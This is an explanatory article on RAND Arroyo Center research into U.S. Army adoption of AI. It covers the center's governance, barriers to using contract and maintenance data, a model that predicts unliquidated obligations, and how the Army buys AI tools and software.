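# RAND Arroyo Center studies on U.S. Army adoption of artificial intelligence

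## What is the Arroyo Center, and why does it study AI in the Army?

The RAND Arroyo Center is the U.S. Army's research center for studies and analysis. The Army funds it, and RAND, a nonprofit research institution, runs it within its Army Research Division. The center's researchers advise Army leaders on many subjects, including recruiting, supply, deterrence and weapons buying, and a handful of their recent studies cover artificial intelligence (AI). Army leaders want AI and have written several plans for getting it, so the researchers examine the obstacles to adopting it.

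Much of this AI is machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* classes it as a subdiscipline of AI. A program that predicts when a truck's transmission will fail, for example, has to learn from the records of many earlier failures. The extent to which such data can be found, accessed, read by software and trusted enough to train or run a model is called data readiness.

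### A research center with one main customer

Arroyo is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research institution run by a contractor to provide continuing analysis to one government sponsor. Such centers meet long-term needs that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well, according to *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the section of the federal purchasing regulation that covers them. An FFRDC has access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, that a normal contractor would not see. In return, it must work objectively and independently, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. Federal policy is also that an FFRDC should not use that access to compete with private firms.

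RAND's *About Arroyo* describes the Arroyo Center as the Army's only federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for studies and analysis, and gives 1982 as its founding date. According to SNAC's archival record *Jet Propulsion Laboratory (U.S.). Arroyo Center*, Army officials approached the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California in May 1982 about an analysis center modeled on RAND's relationship with the Air Force. The program took the name Arroyo Center a year later. It must have moved to RAND in 1984, since RAND counted 2014 as the center's thirtieth year there.

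The Arroyo Center Policy Committee, a board of senior Army leaders, oversees the work. The Under Secretary of the Army and the Vice Chief of Staff co-chair it. Most of the other seats on RAND's current list belong to assistant secretaries, heads of Army staff sections and the major commands. The committee meets with Arroyo's managers at least twice a year, reviews the annual research plan and approves individual projects.

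The U.S. Army's *RAND Arroyo Center* (2014) describes two sources of funding for the center. A line in the Army budget pays for the core program, and a command that wants a further study can pay for it as an "add-on". There are usually more proposals than the money can cover, so officials weigh each one by its importance to the Army, the funds available and Arroyo's expertise. The Office of the Secretary of Defense caps the center's total effort for the year. Arroyo's managers can also propose subjects, and the U.S. Army's *AR 5-21 RAND Arroyo Center* (2018), the regulation that governs the center, allows them to spend up to a quarter of the annual budget on exploratory and supporting work.

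Every project also needs a general officer or a senior civilian executive as its sponsor. According to RAND's annual report for 2021, sponsors help formulate the project, provide access to data, monitor progress, review the publication for accuracy, use the findings and implement the recommendations.

The regulation requires every Army organization to give Arroyo prompt and systematic access to documents, data and briefings, within security limits. This access is important for AI research because researchers must examine the Army's files to judge whether the files could be used to train a model. The Army also typically sends eight to ten majors and lieutenant colonels a year to Arroyo as visiting analysts, and each then spends three years on a senior staff. By the 2021 report, 261 officers had taken part.

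The arrangement should also lead to faster decisions on recommendations, because the leader who asked for a study often has authority over the problem. It is hard to tell how often this works. The duty to implement recommendations comes from RAND's annual report, but the regulation does not require sponsors to act on the results or explain why they did not. It does require them to evaluate a project within 90 days of its completion. Its checklist for internal controls has four questions, on matters such as whether the program had its annual review, but none covers what the Army did with a finished study.

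### Can the Army's own research center criticize the Army?

Army leaders choose most of Arroyo's questions, supply the data, check the drafts and evaluate the results. They also decide whether to renew its contract, as they did in 2021, so Arroyo has an obvious reason not to offend them.

RAND is a nonprofit, and it attaches a standard statement to its research reports, including Marcellino, Schwille and colleagues' *Acquiring Publicly Available Information Analytic Tools in a Proprietary Marketplace* (2024). The statement says that all the reports go through rigorous peer review and that RAND's publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. Nonprofit status helps Arroyo's independence most when it advises on which commercial products to buy, but it does not reduce RAND's interest in keeping the Army as a client. Peer review can catch a conclusion that the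 evidence does not support. It is much less useful against a narrow question, because reviewers come in after the sponsor and the researchers have agreed on what to ask.

The Army's regulation gives firmer protection. A sponsor has 30 days to check a completed report for classified material and factual mistakes. The sponsor may not block its release because it criticizes the Army or because its findings conflict with what the sponsor or Army leaders advocate. The sponsor may still refuse release if the report contains classified, proprietary or sensitive information, or factual errors that the researchers have not corrected. Both grounds leave some room for abuse, since the sponsor identifies the errors and "sensitive" can be read broadly.

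Arroyo does publish some criticism of the Army. Marcellino, Grana and colleagues' *Army Analytic Capabilities*, a 2021 study of contracting data, found that Army policy kept data scientists from using common tools, and RAND repeated the finding in its annual report for Army readers. This one case proves little about reports that outsiders haven't seen. Still, the rule on release covers only finished studies, and no similar rule ensures that Arroyo can study subjects Army leaders would rather avoid. Readers of the AI studies should probably worry more that some questions were never studied than that the findings were softened.

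### Which RAND reports are Army studies?

RAND publishes a lot on military AI, and most of what a search turns up may have nothing to do with Arroyo. RAND runs four FFRDCs. One serves the Department of Homeland Security. The other three serve parts of the Defense Department, which the government now also calls the Department of War:

| RAND center | Whom it serves |
|---|---|
| Arroyo Center | The Army |
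| National Defense Research Institute | The Office of the Secretary, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defense agencies, the Navy and the Marine Corps |
| Project AIR FORCE | The Air Force and the Space Force |

Tarraf's *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) came out of the National Defense Research Institute and covers the whole Defense Department, though it is the report most easily mistaken for an Army study. Congress and the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's AI office, asked for it. RAND's *Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* belongs to Project AIR FORCE and works through cases in air attack planning, sensor management and personnel rescue. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advise the Department of the Air Force, and their advice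 includes a plan to keep analysts from losing their skills once AI does part of the work.

Some of this would apply to soldiers too, but the Air Force has its own data systems and buying offices, so a finding about them is weak evidence about the Army's.

It is harder to tell whether Arroyo produced *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues. The researchers adapted a commercial tabletop wargame so that U.S. and Russian companies could fight with robotic combat vehicles, and the players found remotely operated vehicles much easier to exploit than autonomous or crewed ones. Ground combat is Army business, but RAND's listing gives neither a center nor a sponsor, and the subject alone doesn't justify crediting the game to Arroyo.

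### The Army's own plans

Army leaders had already heard what Arroyo's researchers were telling them. Raj Iyer, the chief information officer who established the first of the plans below, sat on Arroyo's policy committee in early 2022, so at least one official helped shape both the Army's digital plans and the center's research agenda.

The Army published its Digital Transformation Strategy for the force of 2028 in October 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Army releases Digital Transformation Strategy* (2021). The U.S. Army's *Army Digital Transformation Strategy* reports that digital projects sat in separate silos and that commands wasted the Army's bargaining power by buying software, hardware and services separately. Leaders also had poor visibility into about $15 billion a year in digital spending. Iyer's office proposed to merge 42 separate networks, set up a shared data store in the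 Army's cloud, and provide standard, accredited toolsets for AI and machine learning. It also planned Army-wide license agreements with major vendors and better training for a digital workforce.

The strategy addresses several barriers at once, chiefly missing computing tools and scattered purchasing. It promises to standardize the supply of Anaconda and R, and the need to do so suggests how far the Army had to go, since data scientists elsewhere use this software routinely. Two years later, in the U.S. Army's *Digital transformation laying the foundation*, Leonel Garciga, by then the chief information officer, said the next couple of years would be about "maturing that foundation".

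The Army Data Plan of 2022 takes up the data itself. The U.S. Army's *Army Data Plan* names seven qualities that Army data should have, under the acronym VAULTIS:

- Visible: users can locate the data they need.
- Accessible: authorized users can retrieve it.
- Understandable: they can recognize its content, context and applicability.
- Linked: they can follow the relationships between data elements.
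- Trusted: they can rely on it for decisions.
- Interoperable: different systems represent it in a common way.
- Secure: nobody can use or alter it without authorization.

The first six together nearly define data readiness, but the seventh can conflict with them. In the plan's example, an analyst who joins a dataset on ammunition to one on location may produce something with a higher classification than either had alone. Machine learning often requires joining datasets this way, so an Army office could clean and share all its data and still find that the combined training set is off limits to the people who want to use it.

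For fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the Army chose to run exercises with a small number of operational units, collect their needs and supply solutions, and it planned to spread the lessons later. According to the plan, things had gone well so far in fields where the same people owned the data, the process and the decision, including contracting, finance, logistics, intelligence and cyber operations. The inclusion of contracting seems inconsistent with Arroyo's study of contracting data from the year before, which found that the data was hard to access and analysts didn't have enough tools. The two assessments could both be true if the rest of the Army had even worse problems than contracting did.

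Project ARIA, short for Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence, is the newest of the three and the only one about AI alone. It grew out of a tabletop exercise that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll held with AI experts in September 2025, and the Army announced the project on March 5, 2026. The U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) describes three teams, each working with technology companies. Team Gray is building AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to automate the Army's planning and budgeting process. Team Black is building a "model armory" from which soldiers can request AI models that keep working in "denied environments", where an enemy can cut outside communications. Team Yellowstone is starting at Anniston Army Depot with an agent that predicts which equipment will need maintenance, so that parts arrive in time.

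The barrier here is slow development. Army leaders want working tools in months instead of years, and they hope to get them by going directly to the leading AI firms. The announcement does not identify who will prepare the data these tools need. That matters most for Team Yellowstone, because the 2021 strategy already listed predictive maintenance as a priority use of data. By the time of the announcement, the Army had wanted such a tool for more than four years, and faster development will help little if the maintenance records caused the delay.

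### Arroyo's AI-related studies in order

No Arroyo report covers the Army's adoption of AI as a whole. The way the center gets its work probably explains this, since a sponsor with a contracting problem asks about contracting. AI has also been a small part of the center's output, at least in the one year for which RAND's annual report gives a full list: of 29 publications in 2021, a single title concerned data analysis or machine learning. The main studies are these:

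- **2021:** Marcellino and colleagues, in *Army Analytic Capabilities*, tested whether cloud computing could open up the Army's contract data for analysis and machine learning.
- **2024:** Marcellino and colleagues compared the tools on the market for analyzing news, social media and other publicly available information with the needs of Army Cyber Command.
- **2025:** Wong, Hou and colleagues, in *One Team, One Fight*, a RAND study addressed to the Army in its subtitle, examined the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI in combat tasks.

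## What keeps the Army from using its own data for machine learning?

*Army Analytic Capabilities* (Marcellino et al., 2021) began as a search for savings in the Army's contract files. Army Materiel Command sponsored the study, and the files came from Army Contracting Command, which awarded almost 170,000 contracts worth $56.4 billion in fiscal year 2016. The study describes what stopped the command's data scientists from analyzing these files and how a pilot project got around the obstacles. Marcellino and colleagues think the rest of the Army has the same problems, which is plausible, but they examined only one command.

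### Why analysts couldn't use the contract files

Most of the contract data was unstructured, which the researchers call perhaps the biggest barrier. A database can sort contracts by date or price if someone has entered those details in separate fields. The command had some data of this kind, but most of the detail was in PDFs, emails and spreadsheets. Many of the PDFs were only scanned images, so a search for "mowing" would find nothing in a contract for mowing. Large contracts, under which Army offices place many separate orders, were especially likely to be unreadable by software.

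The command also stored the files in a proprietary archive format that people couldn't open without the right software. Even the structured data was hard to use, because the network was too slow and unstable for analysts to query all of it. They worked computer by computer and had trouble sharing their work.

The last barrier was Army policy, which barred the command's data scientists from installing software that the Army had not already approved and was especially strict about tools for reaching remote computers. Malicious code can hide in a free software library, and a program that can send data to a remote server can also leak it. Marcellino and colleagues accept that the Army has to protect its networks but point out that data scientists can't do their jobs without such software. They suggest that the G-6, the staff section responsible for networks, give data scientists wider permissions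 and review the software they need.

This seems like a reasonable compromise, though the researchers don't estimate how much risk the extra permissions would add. A list of approved tools also needs constant updating, since data-science software changes often.

### How the pilot worked

The researchers made the files searchable in four steps:

1. They extracted nine years of contracts, about 500,000 in all, from the proprietary archive. The conversion took considerable effort and expertise.
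2. They indexed the files with Apache Solr, a free, open-source search program. An index lets software find a document without reading through the whole collection.
3. They ran optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text, on the documents.
4. They built a simple search page on top. An analyst could search for "cut" and "grass", look at the results and learn that "groundskeeping" was another useful term.

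All of this ran in the cloud, on computers rented from a provider. The researchers write that building its own system would have been prohibitively expensive for the command, while a cloud service charges for storage and use. Their report gives no cost for either option. It also gives no error rate for the character recognition, and a misread number in a contract could later cause errors in a model. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the Army could use ordinary software to open up its files, but weaker evidence that the cloud was the cheapest way to do it.

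The researchers then set out a plan for turning the pilot into a permanent service:

| | During the pilot | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Copy samples once; combine structured and unstructured data | Schedule and automate the updates and text extraction |
| **Computing environment** | Researchers manage it, with the option of commercial products | Dedicated IT staff manage permissions, and successful research moves into daily use |
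| **Analysis** | Describe the data and try out predictions | Extend the models beyond the sample, tune them and monitor them |

Security requirements increase as the work moves from the first stage to the second.

To avoid duplicated work, the researchers advise the command to use "infrastructure as code", which means that engineers write the setup of a computing system as a file of instructions. Another command can then copy the file to get the same system. The researchers also advise the command to write down what its different users need before it chooses any products.

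They lean toward open-source software, but more cautiously, and recommend that the Army compare the costs and benefits first. Vendors told them that proprietary products perform better, and such products can come with support and be tailored to the customer. But the researchers had just spent a lot of effort getting data out of a proprietary format.

They mainly recommended that the Army as a whole run several similar pilots immediately and write a policy on open-source tools and cloud storage. They also said it should aim to give analysts a scalable computing environment for all key operational and business data, perhaps within a year.

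### A model that predicts leftover money

To show what the Army could do with accessible data, the researchers trained a model to find contracts with unliquidated obligations (ULOs), which are funds the Army has committed to a contract but not yet paid out. The Army loses any of this money that remains when the fund is canceled.

The researchers used data on 300,000 contracts from fiscal years 2012 to 2014, with 150 features for each, such as its length, value and purchasing office. They analyzed the data with a random forest, a well-established method that builds many decision trees. Each tree sorts contracts by simple questions, such as whether the contract lasts more than two years, and the method takes the most common answer among the trees.

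Marcellino and colleagues report three scores for the model:

- **Accuracy, 88 percent:** the share of all its predictions that were right.
- **Precision, 68 percent:** the share of the contracts it flagged that really had ULOs.
- **Recall, 82 percent:** the share of the contracts with ULOs that it flagged.

The accuracy score sounds better than it is, because most contracts have no ULO. The study's text puts the share with ULOs at about 25 percent. But its breakdown by type of purchase, which covers about 137,000 contracts, works out at 21.6 percent, and this fits the three scores better. The researchers don't convert their scores into numbers of contracts, but anyone can do it from their figures. For every 1,000 contracts, the results would be roughly:

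| | Had a ULO | Had no ULO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the model** | 177 | 83 | 260 |
| **Not flagged** | 39 | 701 | 740 |
| **Total** | 216 | 784 | 1,000 |

Someone who guessed that no contract ever had a ULO would be right 784 times out of 1,000, while the model is right 878 times. That is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than a reader would assume by comparing 88 percent with zero or a coin toss.

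Precision and recall are better measures of the model's usefulness. If a contracting officer had time to check 260 contracts, about 177 would have ULOs if the officer used the model's list, compared with about 56 if the officer picked contracts at random. The officer would still check 83 contracts without ULOs and miss 39 that have them.

The published report doesn't state whether the researchers tested the model on contracts outside its training data. A random forest can score very well on the data it was trained on and worse on new contracts. Fuller performance results are in a longer technical version that RAND did not publish.

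There also seems to be a mistake in the study's interpretation of its results. According to the text, equipment purchases had the most contracts with ULOs. But the breakdown lists 30,246 equipment contracts with a ULO rate of 9.7 percent, or about 2,900 with ULOs. Advisory and assistance services had almost as many contracts and a rate of 42.8 percent, or about 12,700 with ULOs. (The 30,246 can't be a count of only the equipment contracts with ULOs, because that would imply over 310,000 equipment contracts, more than the whole dataset.) A manager looking for leftover money would therefore do better to start with advisory services.

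It is also unclear how much the model depended on the rest of the pilot. The researchers name only two sources for its data, both structured: the Army's financial system and the federal database of contract awards. So the study's most impressive result apparently didn't need the half-million scanned contracts. It may not have needed much computing power either, because 300,000 contracts with 150 features make a table of 45 million entries, which an ordinary laptop can handle. For this kind of work, permission to install the software and a copy of the data would have been enough. Cloud computing matters much more for reading and searching the scanned files.

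### Why a prediction is not yet a saving

Marcellino and colleagues describe the potential reallocation from their model as "on the order of $1 billion" and, in their conclusion, call it an immediate opportunity. The figure is better treated as a rough indication of how much money is involved.

Timing is one obstacle. The researchers defined a ULO as money left over when the fund is canceled, so the model must have been trained on contracts whose funds had already been canceled. If the billion dollars was in those contracts, the Army could no longer recover it. The model would have to find similar money in current contracts, early enough for the Army to act.

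Funds expire before they are canceled, and a warning about excess funds is useful only if it arrives before they expire. In an account of its own work on the problem, the U.S. Army explains that contracting officers often didn't notice excess funds until the money had expired and they could no longer use it for other priorities.

Some of the model's inputs might not be known when officials award a contract. "Ultimate contract value" covers the contract's whole duration, and the current value in old records may include changes that officials made late in the contract's life. The contract's length is also uncertain at the start if the completion date can change. Using the final figures therefore gives the model information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. This may not invalidate the model, since its two most important features were the code for the fund and the organization managing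 it, both of which officials know at the time of award. But the researchers would need to retrain the model using only what was known at a given date, and then test it on later contracts.

Even when a warning is timely and correct, the Army gets no money back until an officer checks whether the contractor still has bills to send and formally takes back the excess, a step called deobligation. If the officer acts on one of the false alarms, the Army may take money from a contract that needs it. ULOs in the study's data ranged up to $100 million, but the model predicted only whether a contract would have one, so a flagged contract might have very little to recover.

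In March 2020, while the Arroyo study was still under way, Army Contracting Command started working with the team behind Army Vantage, the Army's data analysis platform. In six weeks they joined data from five systems and designed a tool that uses AI to predict which contracts have excess funds and shows when the money expires. According to the U.S. Army, the command deobligated more than $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2020, compared with about $2.0 to $2.6 billion in earlier years.

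This result is encouraging, but the project had no comparison group. The tool started at one site and expanded only in June, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many spending plans in the same months. Seeing all the balances and expiry dates in one place may have helped more than the predictions did. Still, the project shows that the command could overcome much of its access problem quickly. That may be why the Army Data Plan of 2022 counted contracting among its successes.

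### Access to data in 2026

Other parts of the Army were slower. On April 3, 2026, almost six years after the Arroyo researchers finished their work, the Army opened a Data Operations Center to help units get data they can't reach. Army Times reported that datasets had often sat on separate systems or required different security clearances. Officials describe the center as a "9-1-1 for data" in the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026). The center's staff find the official source for the data, set up a secure connection and send the data where a unit needs it.

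A unit with a problem calls the center or files a ticket. One team, on call day and night, sorts the requests, a second works out solutions, and a third documents them for the next unit with the same problem. Documenting solutions resembles Arroyo's advice that the Army record its first successes and reuse them. According to DefenseScoop's *Army’s new data operations center may stay ‘lean’ on people* (2026), the center had 25 people and had received 68 requests by late May, including at least one supporting the Iran war and one from the Surgeon General's office.

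Harper (2026) reported in November, in *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year*, that the center's deputy, Chad Nash, said problems that had taken perhaps two months at the beginning now took days. Nash did not say how many problems had been solved that quickly. The Army has extended the pilot until October 1, 2027, partly because it needs time to create permanent positions for the center's staff, who are still on loan from other organizations.

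A help desk can fix connections between datasets one at a time, but rules keep some datasets apart. Col. Richard Becker of the Army's intelligence and security command said in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* that policy requires separate networks for different classifications and partners. Becker would prefer a single network for all the data. That would make training data much easier to assemble, but an intruder or a careless user might also reach more of it.

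Authority over data is another difficulty. INFORMS's *Data as a Strategic Asset* (2026), an article on the Army's data reforms, blames unclear ownership for much of the trouble in sharing data. The chief data officer is responsible for the Army's data but often can't force other offices to comply. The Army has still made progress, and its catalog now has more than 150 validated data products.

The Army is also working on software approval, the barrier that surprised Arroyo's researchers most. In October 2026 it launched Project Gatekeeper, which Mitchell (2026) describes in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* as a way to speed up security accreditation for vendors. This should help with commercial products, but it may do less for a data scientist who wants a free software library, since there may be no vendor to apply for it.

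### Accurate data is a separate problem

An audit by six captains at the Army's AI Integration Center suggests that the Army has problems with both its data and how it manages that data. When the Data Operations Center opened, Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the head of the G-6, told reporters that the Army had "a data management problem" and not a data problem.

In *Dirty Data*, Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026) examined 196,516 observations from the records of 4,097 Caterpillar D7 bulldozers. About 62 percent of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies in their records, such as an odometer that ran backward. In an example published with DVIDS's *Dirty Data* (2026), a bulldozer's reading jumped by more than 12,000 miles between two entries.

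The captains also give a figure of over 82 percent, which they describe at the start of the article as the share of observations that were useless and later as the share of records with anomalous mileage. If the first description is right, each dozer had on average about 48 observations, of which fewer than nine were usable, and that is very little for a model that has to learn how use leads to breakdowns.

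Records of repair work had similar problems. In a typical month, more than half of the labor-hour entries were 0.1 or 0.2 (6 or 12 minutes), even though the Army's technical manuals allow several hours for many of the tasks. Some of the short entries may be accurate, but an analyst can't tell which. The errors are easy to miss in a summary because a few very large entries offset the many tiny ones and make the total look normal.

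Callahan and colleagues blame incentives. Mechanics have to enter their hours by hand, get almost nothing back from the system and face pressure to report on time. Their commanders answer for the share of working hours that mechanics spend on maintenance, which gives units a reason to make the number look good. The U.S. Army's *Show Me the Data!* instead presents accurate records as part of a soldier's professional duty. The incentive explanation seems more useful, since reminding soldiers of their duty doesn't reduce the time it takes to enter hours.

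Better access wouldn't fix any of this. The Data Operations Center could deliver the dozer readings to a commander in minutes, from the official source, without making them any more accurate. The captains' paper is subtitled "Vantage is Not Enough", and Vantage is the same platform that helped the contracting command find its excess money. Contract records may be more reliable because a contractor who is paid the wrong amount will complain, whereas nobody loses money when a dozer's odometer is wrong.

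Marcellino and colleagues mainly addressed access. They also recommended a dedicated staff to manage and clean the contract data, but cleaning has limits because an analyst who deletes an impossible reading may be unable to recover the true one. RAND's *Equipment Sustainment Data in Standard Army Management Information Systems* covers a wider range of problems. It groups slow approvals with scattered databases, and wrong serial numbers with inconsistent ages and poor records of equipment use. It also found that the Army failed to record or keep some important data.

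The captains propose making accurate entries useful to the people who make them. Their example is the Aviation Maintenance Analytics Platform, which replaced paper training records for aircraft mechanics. Mechanics log tasks as they do them and can see their own progress, while the software fills in repeated information and catches some errors. The platform's developers have since used the data to train a model that predicts mechanics' capability. The captains call the data clean, but they don't give an error rate to compare with that of the dozer records, and units that adopt an experimental tool may be more careful than most.

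Even if the approach works everywhere, it can improve only new records. Project ARIA's Team Yellowstone, which is building the maintenance agent at Anniston Army Depot, may have to rely on the depot's own repair records or on sensors until units have a few years of reliable mileage records.

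## Who should buy and govern the Army's AI tools?

To analyze publicly available information (PAI), such as news and social media, many Army organizations also rely on data feeds and tools that they buy from private companies. Marcellino and colleagues examined these purchases in their 2024 Arroyo study to help Army Cyber Command get more for its money.

RAND Arroyo Center researchers found that units bought feeds and tools ad hoc, with little coordination. The Army had no single proponent, or office formally responsible, for publicly available information (PAI). It also had no program of record, which would have brought approved requirements, a budget line and a manager.

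### Why separate purchases cost more

The researchers listed the PAI capabilities that Army Cyber Command needed, identified the available commercial and government products, and looked for needs that no product covered. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but a product can have the right features and still work badly, so the Army would have to test any product before buying it.

Prices and a lack of knowledge made it harder for the Army to work with companies. Army organizations at several levels also didn't know whether another part of the Army already met their data needs, according to a finding from the Arroyo study cited in *Scaling the Use of Publicly Available Information Across the U.S. Government* (Armbruster, O'Saben and Tran, 2025). A unit in that position can easily pay for data the Army already has.

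Armbruster and colleagues wrote their paper for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs other federal research centers, and their own figures cover the whole federal government. They profiled 84 vendors of public and commercial data. From fiscal year 2021 to 2024, more than 30 agencies made 879 awards to 40 of these vendors, worth about $318 million, or roughly $362,000 per award. Only about 19 percent of the money went through ordering contracts, under which the government negotiates prices and terms once and offices then place orders as needed. The government typically spends 30 to 40 percent of its contract money that way.

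The comparison isn't entirely fair. The figures leave out awards of $7.5 million or more, which may be more likely to go through ordering contracts, and some of the 879 awards must have paid for quite different data. But many vendors resell similar data, so two offices could buy nearly the same thing from different companies without noticing.

A vendor that sells to ten units separately has no reason to offer the discount it would give to one customer buying ten licenses. Each unit may also pay to clean the data and connect it to its own systems. A company that can't predict next year's orders is less likely to invest in what the Army needs.

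Separate purchases can also make the Army more dependent on its vendors. A license may forbid a unit to share data with neighboring units, and some platforms let analysts export very little, so years of work can end up inside one company's product. A small customer has little power to negotiate better terms. Arroyo's researchers had already encountered a similar problem with the proprietary archive that held the Army's contracts.

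The Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle shows how much AI licenses can cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that one proposal priced the license for the vehicle's AI targeting software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Army officials rejected the proposal and are looking for cheaper terms. The fleet-wide total made the problem obvious, but an office buying only ten licenses would not see that total.

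### What central buying could cost

Marcellino and colleagues recommend that the Army appoint a PAI proponent for the whole service to coordinate purchases and work with industry. They want the Army to invest first in tools that serve many purposes and in capabilities scarce in its current inventory. They also advise it to match its demand for data to the supply, so that the growing volume doesn't overwhelm it.

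Central buying also has drawbacks. Someone has to collect every unit's needs before negotiating, and the resulting contract may not suit any unit very well. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had this problem with an AI tool for disaster planning. GAO found that the agency used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but then couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

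A central office can also commit every unit to the wrong product. A senior federal purchasing official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and warned agencies against choosing the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. If ten units choose separately, some of them will probably choose well.

Big contracts may favor big companies too, which is presumably why the Arroyo researchers also want a strategy for working with smaller ones. Armbruster and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a lead contractor searches the market and hires small vendors as subcontractors. This saves the government work, but it puts another company between the vendors and the soldiers using their products.

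Central buying can start quickly, though finding out whether the tools work takes much longer. In 2026 the Army's principal cyber adviser brought 14 leading companies to the Pentagon for an exercise modeled on Project ARIA, and by August the Army was about to invite proposals for AI agents that respond to cyber threats, according to the military communications association AFCEA.

The best arrangement is probably an ordering contract with several vendors. A central office would negotiate prices, data rights and security terms, and units would choose the product. A unit with an unusual need could still buy separately if it told the central office what it had bought. This fits Arroyo's advice, because a proponent can coordinate purchases without making them all.

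### Software that is never finished

Traditionally, a program office develops a system and then hands it over for maintenance. Officials from Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI. Models can become less reliable as conditions change, a problem called model drift. A tool that sorts social media posts, for instance, will get worse as people adopt new slang. The officials added that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure it needs afterwards.

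The Defense Department created the software acquisition pathway to deliver software in short, repeated releases. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) sets its rules, which differ from the traditional approach in these ways:

| | Traditional approach | Software acquisition pathway |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements** | Long, detailed documents | A short statement of needs, which officials review at least once a year after fielding |
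| **First result** | Often after years of development | Proof that the software is usable within a year of the first spending on development |
| **Later work** | Maintenance | New capabilities at least once a year |

Programs on the pathway also skip the Pentagon's usual joint process for approving requirements. The Army's acquisition executive normally makes the main decisions and can delegate them.

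The one-year deadline limits how ambitious a first release can be. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) used models of past defense projects to estimate that a release finished within a year would have at most about 250,000 lines of code. AI coding tools may have raised that limit, but a military system still has to be safe and secure before anyone uses it.

The pathway is also meant for custom software, but much of what Army Cyber Command needs is already on the market. A subscription to a commercial data feed doesn't need a development program, though someone should still check each year whether it is worth renewing.

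In March 2024, Army leaders made this way of working the norm for the service. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Gets Aggressive on Software Reforms* identifies the policy as Army Directive 2024-02. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces new policy to drive adoption of agile software development practices* (2024), it made five changes:

- Programs write short, high-level statements of need and involve soldiers throughout development.
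- They use the software acquisition pathway as much as possible, with contracts that can change as needs do.
- Officials cut duplicate tests and simplify security approvals.
- Programs no longer hand software over to maintenance, and instead plan to improve it for as long as the Army uses it.
- A new contracting center at Aberdeen Proving Ground and a team of software experts at headquarters help the programs.

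The contracting center began work in June 2024 and has since trained contracting officers and prepared playbooks, according to the U.S. Army's *Reimagining Contracts in the Digital Era*. These steps are useful, but they don't show that soldiers get software any sooner.

Short statements of need can also cause trouble if the contract is equally vague. The Pentagon first funded Maven, its program for finding objects in imagery, without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly. Maven officials told GAO that they then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. So the Army can keep its statement of need short, but it should still specify how well the software has to perform.

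### Gaps that remained in 2026

Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, compares how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, measures their methods against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy and a new defense law, and finds six gaps:

- **Authorization:** Security approval routinely takes three to six months or longer, while the strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their public release.
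- **Data:** The services label and store data differently, so one service may have to rework its data before it can retrain another's model.
- **Testing:** The services have no common standard of evidence, and none has to accept another's results.
- **Intellectual property:** Older contracts and commercial licenses may limit a model to one program or service.
- **Workforce:** Buyers in different services lack shared training and vocabulary.
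- **Cybersecurity:** The required tests don't include a formal stage in which testers attack the model.

These department-wide gaps mostly concern cooperation between services, but Courtney also describes two problems that are particularly bad in the Army. Its program offices are organized around equipment, such as aircraft or ground vehicles, so the office for a vehicle typically buys that vehicle's AI. Two offices could therefore pay for similar targeting aids that don't work together. The Army also uses everything from cloud systems on its bases to disconnected computers in the field, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. Project Gatekeeper, which the Army launched six months after this paper, could shorten each approval without reducing the number needed.

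Courtney's account of the Army is not fully reliable, because it lists Task Force Lima, a Pentagon-wide group on generative AI, as an Army effort. Its description of the program offices is still plausible and fits what Arroyo found about PAI.

To speed up approvals, Courtney proposes a joint board that would match its checks to the risk. A chatbot would get an automated review within 72 hours, a maintenance predictor a 15-day review, and targeting software a full evaluation. Courtney acknowledges that the board could become a bottleneck, and suggests returning its powers to the services if it misses its deadlines during the first 18 months. This is a good safeguard against delay, but the proposal does less to prevent misclassification, since program managers in a hurry have a strong incentive to describe their software as low-risk.

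### Who owns a program, and who pays for it?

Two reports on the whole Defense Department, both from outside Arroyo, reach similar conclusions about ownership. In its 2019 assessment of the department's readiness for AI, RAND's National Defense Research Institute found that the department's AI strategy had no baselines or metrics and that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center lacked the authority and resources to spread AI across the department. The individual services had similar problems.

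*Evaluating Digital Modernization* (Clayton, Drezner and Schlake, January 2026) is a report to Congress on "digital acquisition", the use of tools such as automated data transfer and simulation to manage weapons programs. RAND's listing doesn't name the center that produced it. Digital acquisition overlaps with AI but isn't the same, so the findings are only indirect evidence about who should run AI programs.

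| Study | Covers | Problem | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcellino and colleagues, Arroyo, 2024 | Army PAI purchases | No single proponent or program of record | Appoint a proponent for the whole Army |
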